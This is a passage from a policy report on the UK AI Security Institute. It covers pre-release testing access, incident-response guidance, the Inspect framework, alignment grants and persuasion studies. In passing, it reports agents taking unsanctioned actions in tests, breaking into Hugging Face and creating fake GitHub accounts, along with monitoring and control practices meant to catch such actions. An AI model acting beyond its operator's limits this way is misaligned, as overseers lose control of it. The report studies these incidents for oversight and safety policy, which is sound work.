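The American case for getting access before Britain is reasonable when it is about timing. A new model may be able to find weaknesses in American power grids or government networks, and each additional group with early access adds to the risk of a leak or accident. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK institute, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. American agencies can also test in classified settings, using knowledge of their own networks that they might not share even with Britain.

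A recent testing incident at the UK institute was also an argument for caution. In July, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 test runs at the institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). None of the reported American explanations mentioned this incident, and American companies had similar accidents that summer. Still, a government deciding who should handle an even more capable model could fairly have asked whether the institute had fixed its controls. The institute did not announce that it had done so until 1 October.

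These arguments support a short delay or security conditions, but not keeping British testers out until launch. A developer can let testers send questions to a model that stays on the company's computers, so outside testing doesn't have to create another copy that someone could steal.

Britain's best argument is that a second tester finds what the first misses. The two institutes have different staff and tests, and in 2025 they reported different flaws in OpenAI's products. A second tester also provides some protection against political influence on testing. Washington promotes the companies whose models it tests and has reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing results. Ruberry noted growing concern about how little the administration had disclosed of its security framework. If only American agencies saw a model early, other governments would have to take their word, or the developer's,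 for what it can do. Britain would also have less time to prepare its own hospitals and companies.

The UK institute is not fully independent either. It needs the companies' goodwill and, after September, the US government's, so it may hesitate to publish embarrassing results. It has still published many results that were unwelcome to the companies, and those are its most credible.

Much of the conflict comes from testing in sequence. If American agencies take the full 30 days that the June order allows and the developer launches on day 31, British testers who have to wait for them get no time before release. Starting both sets of tests on day 1 would give Britain a month without delaying the launch. The two governments intended something similar when they made the agreement that led to their joint tests in 2024. The IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement to improve safety of AI* describes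 their plans for a common approach to testing and at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model.

Unlike parallel testing, a fixed head start might satisfy an administration that wants to secure its own networks before any foreigner sees the model. American agencies could look for urgent dangers alone for the first ten days, and Britain's institute could join for the other twenty. Twenty days would be enough for tests like the institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or a typical attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, each of which took less than a day. It would be too short for the months of attack and repair that did most to improve OpenAI's safeguards in 2025.

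## Turning testing experience into standards

Even with a month of early access, testers see only a nearly finished model. Some of the worst accidents of 2026 happened earlier, inside companies that were still training or testing their models. An institute can try to influence this work, which its testers don't see, by writing down what a careful developer does. If standards bodies, lawmakers or courts later use this advice, it may also affect companies that never let the institute test their models.

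### The British statement of 12 October 2026

On 22 September 2026 the British prime minister told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute set out its part in this work in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

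The institute argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. An unreleased model may already be running code and using the internet, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. Classifiers that screen customers' requests don't help at this stage because the model has no customers yet. The institute therefore calls for new technical practices and controls during development. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes these as guidance on gaps in training and evaluation. The institute wants to develop them with companies and thinks they could later inform formal technical standards.

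The institute also says that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", only to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort. It has no power to mandate anything, and its access to models depends on what Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the companies' goodwill. The timing probably mattered too. A day earlier, the Telegraph had reported that Washington was letting American companies share new models with Britain again, and the US centre's mandate includes guarding those companies against burdensome foreign regulation. A better reason than diplomacy for working with developers is that they know far more than outsiders about how a modern training run works, so rules written without them would probably be bad.

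Four days later, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a detailed list for the same stage of development, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices follow the order of an incident, from preparation and detection to response, recovery and reporting. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. An action that a hacker tricked the agent into taking does not count, because someone instructed it.

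Several of the practices correspond closely to what went wrong in the UK institute's own test in July:

| The UK institute's test, July 2026 | American practice, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents had open internet access | Allow only listed destinations where possible, through a monitored gateway |
| Nobody told the agents to leave outsiders alone | State the scope and limits of the task in the agent's instructions |
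| Later agents used accounts an earlier one had left behind | Use infrastructure once only, and limit communication between agents |
| Monitoring raised the alarm after three days | Watch for unexpected activity, and be able to stop it rapidly |

Most of this is ordinary computer security, and the agencies say they built on existing NIST guidance. But a government body with many specialists had missed all four points, so the advice was evidently worth writing down. By 1 October the UK institute, AISI, had made similar fixes to its own testing, and it published them to help others who do such work.

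The list is weaker on reporting. Some practices apply only to incidents above a certain severity, but the agencies left a common severity score for future work and asked each organisation to set its own criteria until then. A company could therefore decide that an embarrassing incident was too minor to report to the government.

### How advice comes to bind

In the textbook sequence, one company tries a practice, a government body writes it up as guidance, and a standards body turns the guidance into a technical standard. Following the standard becomes mandatory when a law or contract refers to it.

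Frontier safety policies have come closest to becoming standards. In these documents, a company explains how it will test its models for severe risks and respond to the results. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The British government encouraged others to do the same before the Bletchley summit that November, and described the companies' methods in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, and four more later made the same promise.

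*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, relies on frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The California law also requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice. A voluntary NIST document can therefore affect what large developers must report in California, even though no legislator there has voted on it.

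| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First company policies to government write-up | September to about November 2023 | About 2 months |
| First company policies to a joint promise by 16 companies | September 2023 to May 2024 | 8 months |
| First company policies to state law | September 2023 to 2025 | About 2 years |
| First draft of NIST's misuse guidance to the end of comments on the second | July 2024 to March 2025 | 8 months |
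| Usual interval between revisions of an international standard | – | 5 years |

The practice went from company policy to statute in about two years because it skipped the standards bodies, but each legislature then had to settle the details for itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares the rules on reporting incidents. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours, while California and the EU's code of practice vary the deadline with the incident's severity. A company that has an incident must keep track of all these rules. An agreed standard would have given lawmakers one definition and one timetable to copy.

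Guidance can also bind a developer through its customers. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, advises financial institutions to help shape the American standards for AI agents before they affect procurement requirements and supervision. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, including testing and the risks from outside suppliers. A bank that has to satisfy an examiner on those points will ask the company that sold it the model about them, and may write the answers into the contract.

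Courts and insurers could also use the institutes' guidance. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published list of practices is useful evidence of what reasonable care involved at the time. A developer that had ignored a government list would probably have to explain why, even though the list was voluntary. An insurer could ask about the same practices before setting a premium.

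Industry takes seriously the prospect that voluntary guidance will become binding. In its comments on NIST's misuse guidance, SIIA, the trade association of the American software industry, said that lawmakers increasingly use NIST's recommendations as a baseline for policy. It feared that the misuse recommendations would end up in regulation without regard for how hard they were to carry out. The time companies' lawyers spend on such guidance suggests that the companies don't expect it to stay voluntary.

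### American guidance in late 2026

The US centre is better placed than the UK institute to start this process, because its parent body has written technical guidance for industry for decades. Its AI output is still mostly drafts.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Preventing misuse of powerful models | Second draft; comments closed 15 March 2025 |
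| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | First draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for test results | Published |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Designing tests for a particular organisation | First draft; comments closed 6 October 2026 |
| Key Practices | Incidents in training and evaluation | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | First draft; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

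The misuse guidance bears most directly on catastrophic risk, and it has moved slowly. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced the second draft in January 2025, days before the change of administration. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, records no step after comments closed that March. The government turned the institute into CAISI three months later, and its new leaders may have had other priorities.

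Work on measurement has survived the change better. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the benchmark draft, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the draft on uplift studies for comment on 24 November. The framework for an organisation's own tests is called "TEVV-Athlon". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building assessments around what the organisation needs to know, rather than using one test for everybody.

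In February 2026 the centre also began an initiative on standards for AI agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its aims as industry-led standards with American leadership in international bodies, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Much of the early work was gathering outside input. The centre set a 9 March deadline for information on securing agents, and another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, set a 2 April deadline for comments on a concept paper about agents' identity.

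The initiative has commercial aims as well as safety ones. NIST says in its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* that it wants to help agents work together smoothly while "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Identity standards could still reduce risk, because a website that can identify an agent and whoever it acts for can refuse the agent access or trace any damage back to them. The standards would help less against an agent that hides what it is, like the one that created fake GitHub accounts in July.

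Guidance takes much longer when more people have to be consulted. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on 2 November. The report lists an update of NIST's existing incident guidance as future work. By contrast, three agencies published the ten key practices within about three months of the summer's break-ins. Their advice carries less authority than a standard, but it was available while companies were still repairing the faults.

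### Three ways into international standards

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that institutes should have a larger role in international standards because they combine technical expertise with the credibility of government, already cooperate across borders, and can gather the views of their country's companies and researchers. They could also supply the measurements a standard needs. At the time, standards bodies had concentrated on terminology and general risk management, and had produced less on how to test a frontier model.

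The paper proposes three models and rates each on how fast it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept the result, and how much expertise it would bring:

| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration, plus the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
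| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

ISO and IEC are the main international standards organisations, and their joint committee on AI had 39 participating members in August 2024. Each country has one representative, usually its national standards body, so an institute could take part only as an adviser or by getting one of its experts nominated to a working group. In the smaller groups, the institutes would negotiate the text of a standard themselves. The paper treats these approaches as compatible. For instance, a few allied institutes might draft a standard quickly and submit it to ISO/IEC later.

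The most progress has been toward the first model, but it has been limited. The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, finished its first best-practice document in July 2026, but the document does not cover how to interpret results (NAAIMES, 2026). Agreed safety thresholds, the paper's example of what such a group could produce, would depend on that interpretation. An agreement with China looks harder because the US centre's standards work is now openly part of a competition with China. That is a pity, because plans for handling a runaway agent are among the few things each government would want the other's companies to have.

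### Slow committees, interested experts and young methods

The paper concedes that international standard-setting is slow. An ISO/IEC committee can reopen a standard whenever it likes, but it usually does so every five years. If the time horizon for hacking kept doubling every 4.7 months, as the UK institute estimated early in 2026, it would grow about 34-fold in two years, the time safety policies took to reach California's statute book, and almost 7,000-fold in five:

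2^(24/4.7) ≈ 34  2^(60/4.7) ≈ 7,000

No trend is likely to hold for five years, but a standard that names a specific test or score could become useless long before its first revision.

Standard-setters can settle on a method too early even without such growth. Suppose a committee in 2025 had made the UK institute's cap of 2.5 million tokens the standard for hacking tests. Laboratories following it would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy when they had barely begun. The companies would still have received a certificate, which would have given the public a false sense of safety.

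The people who write the guidance admit that testing methods are still at an early stage. NIST introduced its benchmark draft by saying that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the companies' own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls the measurement of AI safety "relatively immature". Hersey (2025), in *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*, reports that the UK institute's director said in March 2025 that nobody should expect mature standards for today's applications while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology.

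SIIA proposed that NIST label a practice "aspirational" wherever it could not yet offer technical guidance. That is honest, but a company could treat the label as permission to do nothing. A better approach is to standardise what testers must disclose before standardising what they must do. A rule adopted in 2025 that every result must state its token budget, tools and number of attempts would still be useful now. Statistical methods also remain useful when better AI models arrive. In AI 800-3, NIST tried out generalised linear mixed models, which can separate the difficulty of individual questions from the ability of the model answering them, on results from 22 frontier models. In many cases they estimated uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

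Overlap with existing standards bodies is a smaller problem than it looks, because institutes can write drafts for those bodies to develop. NIST alone has several documents on evaluation in progress, and the Frontier Model Forum has its own. But NIST is trying to connect this work to formal standards by writing "zero drafts", proposed texts that standards bodies can start from. In 2025 it outlined one on testing that it wanted to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. This approach lets an institute's experts write the first text and a standards body run the vote, which suits the strengths of each. In Europe, institutes could supply drafts and evidence in the same way to CEN-CENELEC, which writes the standards meant to support the AI Act.

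The influence of companies is the harder objection, because nobody can write useful guidance on training frontier models without help from the few firms that train them. The AI Alliance, whose members include technology companies, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations, which may have been good ones, in the second draft of its guidance on misuse. In October 2026 a White House plan went further towards industry control. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the plan might let leading companies set up their own organisation for safety and security standards.

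The 2024 paper argues that institutes could protect standards bodies from capture by advising them in the public interest, since those bodies mostly lack AI expertise and rely on their domestic industry for information. The argument is sound, but an institute that needs a company's permission to test its models is not an ideal check on that company. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) sensibly suggests that governments build on emerging industry practices but keep authority over the requirements. Microsoft's support for mandatory government testing before release is more persuasive than a campaign group's would be, because Microsoft sells AI.

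Leaving everything to the companies has also had problems. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, which campaigns for regulation, says that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that "no external standard stood in the way". Even an imperfect standard would at least have made those retreats easier to see.

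### Has guidance changed what any company does?

The best evidence that institutes have changed companies' behaviour is still that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed vulnerabilities in 2025 after testers showed them working attacks. The UK AI Security Institute had also described its experience of this kind of testing in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, but in their accounts the two companies credit the testers' findings and expertise, not the published principles.

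OpenAI's new approach to training is the most tempting candidate. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks, like those used in the nuclear and aviation industries. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation, which are much the same problems that the October documents address.

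But OpenAI published them on 28 September, two weeks before the British statement and 18 days before the American list. The institutes may have influenced the company in private, or the company may have influenced them. The most likely explanation is that they were all responding to the same break-ins.

Guidance has spread more visibly between governments. The Network's document refers readers to NIST's benchmark draft for advice on testing agents, only months after NIST published it. Shared guidance helps institutes compare their results, but it does not make any company's model safer until the company uses it too.

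Researchers could trace the guidance's influence on companies by looking for its distinctive features in what companies do. One item on the American list is for organisations to set criteria for near-misses, defined as events that caused no control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a developer that has disclosed only actual incidents starts to report near-misses and uses the same definition, the October document is a plausible cause. The case would be stronger if the change came after a few months without a scandal that could also explain it.

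## Research and shared tools: Inspect, grants and published studies

Software adoption is easier to trace than the influence of written guidance, because an organisation that adopts a new tool usually gives up an old one. The UK institute's testing framework, Inspect, has spread this way since 2024, without any company having to share an unreleased model. The institute also funds outside scientists and publishes its own studies, but the effects of that work are slower and harder to trace.

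### Inspect and the Engineering Playbook

Anyone who tests a language model needs a program that sends it questions, runs any tools it calls, grades its answers and records everything. Teams often wrote their own, which wasted effort and made results hard to compare. In May 2024 the institute released its version, Inspect, as open-source software.

The documentation for AISI's *Inspect* framework describes a test as having three parts. The dataset is a list of questions, each with a target answer or instructions for grading. Solvers are the steps that produce an answer. The simplest passes the question to the model and collects the reply, while others make the model reason first or let it work as an agent with tools. The scorer compares the answer with the target. A "task" joins the three parts so a single command can run them.

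The documentation's example is the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to test whether a person can infer what someone else believes. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to predict where she will look for it. Three solvers make the model think step by step, answer, and criticise its own answer. The target is the word "pantry", but the model may reply with a paragraph, so the scorer is another model that judges whether the reply is right. Users can run the same test on a different company's model by changing one name in the command.

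The best evidence of Inspect's adoption comes from two private evaluators that had already built their own frameworks. Apollo Research replaced its framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly because Inspect had features that, in a remark AISI quotes, "would take us months to build ourselves". Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also praises the institute's developers, who often answered complex questions within hours and added many features by the next morning. METR also switched to Inspect. METR's *Vivaria*, the home page of its older tool, recommends Inspect for new projects, and METR has since built its own cloud testing platform on top of Inspect.

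Other governments use Inspect too. On the funding site Manifund, the maintainers of Inspect Evals, a companion library of ready-made tests, name the US centre among their users. Allaire introduced the library in *Announcing Inspect Evals* in November 2024 with dozens of tests, and by June 2026 it had more than 200. The evidence about companies is weaker. Husain (2025) reported in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* that Anthropic, DeepMind and Grok had adopted Inspect, but he was introducing a guest lecture by its creator, JJ Allaire, and did not describe what the companies use it for. They may run routine benchmarks on Inspect without using it for decisions about safety.

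METR and Apollo would have kept testing models without Inspect, so what they gained was programming time to spend on harder tests. The gain is probably larger for a new institute or a small university group, which might not test at all if it had to start from nothing. The institute wrote its Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, for such teams. It covers the equipment and working methods that surround a test, in five layers:

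| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Writing tests that others can repeat and compare across companies |
| Isolate | Running tests safely, with precautions that match the risk |
| Connect | Managing, auditing and paying for calls to the companies' models |
| Run | The machines, data and computing that a researcher works with each day |
| Scale | Hosting the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer |

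The last layer is especially useful to countries whose institutes have no agreements with American developers and so depend on open-weight models.

Later in 2026 the institute added more free tools, according to UK AISI. Transect helps people follow what an agent did during a long run. Another, optstop, saves money by ending a test once its result is precise enough. To estimate a success rate *p* to within a margin *m*, a tester needs roughly this many runs:

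*n* ≈ 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

Measuring a model's success rate with a margin of error of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs if the model succeeds half the time, but about 19 if it succeeds 95% of the time. At $85 a run, the cost for Opus 4.6 on a cyber range, stopping after 19 runs instead of 100 would save almost $7,000.

The drawback of a shared framework is that a fault in a popular scorer could mislead METR, Apollo and two governments at once, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Inspect's code is public and more than 240 people have contributed to it, so somebody is more likely to notice a fault, but evaluators should still repeat their most important results with different software. Using the same framework also doesn't guarantee comparable results, because evaluators may set different token budgets, although Inspect's detailed logs make such differences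 easier to find.

Inspect no longer depends entirely on the institute. Allaire developed it during what Husain calls a sabbatical there, and later founded Meridian Labs, a non-profit that now hosts it. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic gave its testing tool, Petri, to Meridian so that no single AI lab would control it. If a future government closed the institute, evaluators could keep using and improving Inspect.

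### The Alignment Project

The institute set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 to get new ideas for making models safe, which tools for measuring models don't provide. Alignment research is the study of how to build AI that does what people intend, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight.

The fund started with just over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants in February 2026. By then, new partners had raised the total to £27 million. The backers include the Canadian and Australian institutes, two British public research funders, several philanthropies, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

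More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for 60 grants, so about one in 13 succeeded. AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the grants at £50,000 to £1 million each. They would average £450,000 if the projects received the whole fund. Some grantees also get free computing and regular advice from the institute's researchers.

The fund deliberately chose topics that it thinks the safety community underrates, as The Alignment Project explained in its research agenda. The grantees include:

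- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of incentives to the rules and institutions around AI systems.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict.
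- Benjamin Van Roy, also at Stanford, who is working on a general mathematical account of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E.

OpenAI justified its contribution by arguing that the dominant methods may stop working as AI improves, so the field needs outside work that is "uncorrelated" with them. For example, if two approaches to alignment each have a 30% chance of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If they rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 30%. A public fund can reasonably pay for ideas that a company would consider too unlikely to work or too slow.

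There is no good public figure for what the leading developers spend on their own safety research, and any total would depend on what counted as safety research. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, is both safety research and product development. At a hypothetical salary of $3 million each, £27 million would roughly pay for a year's work by about a dozen of the researchers whom companies compete hardest to hire. Universities pay far less, so the same money would fund more researchers there. The fund is also large compared with other grants for outside safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported a little over $5 million for 11 projects.

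The institute's list of publications up to late October 2026 contains no report on what the 60 projects have found. Eight months is too short to judge work of this kind, particularly the mathematics. A more immediate concern is whether the funding will continue. In February the institute said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. It later wrote that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. A single round can fund a project, but it is unlikely to persuade a university to create a permanent post in a new field.

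The fund also has to protect its independence from its donors and advisers. Companies including OpenAI provide part of the money, but the institute's staff, outside reviewers and a moderation board assess the applications, so OpenAI can help fund a project without choosing it. AISI lists Bengio as one of the fund's expert advisers, and his organisation received a grant. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when so few people know the subject, but the institute did not explain in its announcement how it had handled this one.

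It has also made smaller grants. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 in April 2025 for work to protect services such as healthcare and financial markets from AI-related failures. AISI's Challenge Fund offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 and asks applicants for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". That is the right test for any public grant, but it is hard to apply because every applicant has a reason to claim to meet it.

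### The persuasion study

The institute's largest published experiment tested the common fear that chatbots could change people's political opinions on a huge scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults talk with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them to adopt a set position on one of 707 political issues. More than 76,000 people took part, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*

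Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the participants' average final rating with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. People could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive:

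| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the reply most likely to persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

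Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference to how persuasive the models were, and extra training after the initial phase could matter more than size. With software to select its replies, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. These results contradict popular assumptions, and a government that worried only about the largest models, or about campaigns that exploit personal data, would miss much of the danger.

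Conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The team estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would shift opinion by about 16 points on average, and by more than 26 among people who initially disagreed.

Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up increased its inaccurate claims but not its effect on opinion. The institute suggests that a model runs out of good facts and starts using weaker ones.

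### What later experiments changed

Some of the institute's researchers soon found that a chatbot's effect on people's opinions is a poor guide to its effect on their behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a chatbot raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and arguing with facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies at getting people to sign. The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause, so a test that measures only changes in opinion could miss a chatbot that is good at mobilising supporters.

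Both projects paid people to have the conversation, and the first team had warned that people might not sit through long political arguments with a chatbot in ordinary life. A university study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), has now tested this. The researchers built an assistant and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of it. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant. This shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), an effect barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36.

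Part of the reason is that the subject often didn't come up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, the assistant mentioned basic income to only 60% of the people it was supposed to persuade. If only those people were affected, their average shift was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.057. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark seems much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

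Together, the experiments suggest that governments should worry more about chatbots that hold people's attention for a long political conversation than about subtle hints in everyday answers. Open persuasion is easier to see and regulate, and disclosure may help too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them makes it less persuasive. The chatbot in that experiment made almost three times as many claims per message as those in the *Science* study, yet 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. A result from one newer model isn't enough to overturn the earlier finding, but the conflict between persuasion and accuracy may already be weakening.

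The institute was probably not the only body that could have done this work. Scientific American reported that *Nature* published another study of chatbots' influence on political attitudes on the same day, and Velez and colleagues ran their field experiment with a private grant. But few university groups could test 19 models on so many people, and a developer would have had less reason to publish evidence that a newer version of its own model made more false claims. The institute's advantage was its scale and independence rather than secret knowledge, since most of the models were publicly available.

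The study's clearest effect so far has been on other research. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) draws on it in a review of how to test for manipulation, and Velez and colleagues designed their experiment around the question it left open. It is much harder to identify a developer that trained a model differently because of the study.

### The case for research as the main lever

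Research is less exposed to politics than pre-deployment testing. The White House's request to hold new models back from Britain did not stop anyone from using Inspect or reading published papers. Research can also help with open-weight models. In October 2026, the institute reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, although further training might undo it.

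Governments also have a good economic reason to fund this work. A company that pays for a better testing framework or a new theory of alignment bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its competitors, so companies tend to spend too little on it.

How long the benefit lasts depends on the kind of research. Evaluators still rely on Inspect more than two years after its release. The persuasion study's methods are also still useful, but the newest models it tested dated from the first half of 2025, and its finding about accuracy was open to doubt by August 2026. Funding tools and methods therefore looks like a safer long-term public investment than funding measurements of current models, even when the measurements are more newsworthy.

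The main weakness of research is that companies can ignore it. When the institute reported a working attack to OpenAI in 2025, a specific team had a specific fault to fix before a launch. No specific team has to respond to a published paper. Tools largely avoid this problem because they save their users time. But if a safety method makes a model slower or more expensive, companies may not adopt it until a law requires it or a customer demands it.

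Staffing is another limit. The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100, including former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It cannot match their old employers' pay, but it offers early access to leading models, plenty of computing power and the chance to publish. Some researchers on the persuasion study also list posts at Oxford. This kind of arrangement gives the institute help from people who might never become full-time civil servants.

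Institutes have to keep researchers as well as hire them. A team of 100 would have to replace 50 people a year if they stayed for two years on average, but only 25 if they stayed for four. Figures on how long people stay would be more informative than salary comparisons. Departures do less damage when a team has written down what it knows, which is another reason to produce something like the Playbook. Inspect has continued since its creator left the institute.

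AI systems that can do research may ease the shortage of staff, because a public body that can't afford another expert may still be able to pay for a lot of computing. The persuasion team, for example, used AI to check 466,769 factual claims. At five minutes per claim, this would have taken one person about 22 years of full-time work.

But companies can use the same help, and they have stronger unreleased models and far more computing power. They will probably produce more than any public team on problems where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as writing routine tests. If companies publish that work, a public team adds little by repeating it.

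Field experiments and independent checks of research will become more valuable. AI can't shorten an eight-week experiment or replace the thousands of people it needs. As AI produces more safety research, governments will also need someone without a commercial stake to judge which results to believe. The persuasion team could trust its automated fact-checker only because professional human fact-checkers had rated a sample of the same claims and largely agreed with it. An institute with a limited budget should reserve money for human checks and experiments, even if AI takes over most of its programming.

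## Summits, the institutes' network and the International AI Safety Report

Good research on AI risk has little effect on relations between countries if governments don't know about it or distrust whoever produced it. Convening is meant to fix this by bringing governments, companies and scientists together so that they come to share more beliefs about the risks. This matters because two governments can agree to limit something only if both think it is dangerous and can recognise it.

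CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) gives the example of the G7's code of conduct, which calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" AI but doesn't define either word technically. If countries measured robustness on one scale, each could still choose how much to require, as they do with the safety of cars and aircraft. Companies also wouldn't have to prove their products safe by a different measure for each government.

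### From Bletchley to Geneva

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". They also asked for a regular scientific report on those risks.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made safety promises and US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched the institutes' network. According to CFG, governments and companies also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including the point where a model's abilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. They planned to confirm the thresholds in Paris in February 2025.

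Thresholds would have been valuable because they specify which test results call for action. When the UK institute published the results of its hacking tests on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in 2026, governments had not agreed on any such threshold.

The Paris summit produced no such thresholds. Its declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and Britain and the United States declined to sign it.

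| Summit | Name or motto | Main results for frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | A declaration on frontier risks; a mandate for the International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | The institutes' network; company promises; a plan for shared thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | No thresholds |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | A showcase for the Report's second edition |
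| Geneva, June 2027 (planned) | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | Reliable and responsible AI is one of two priorities |

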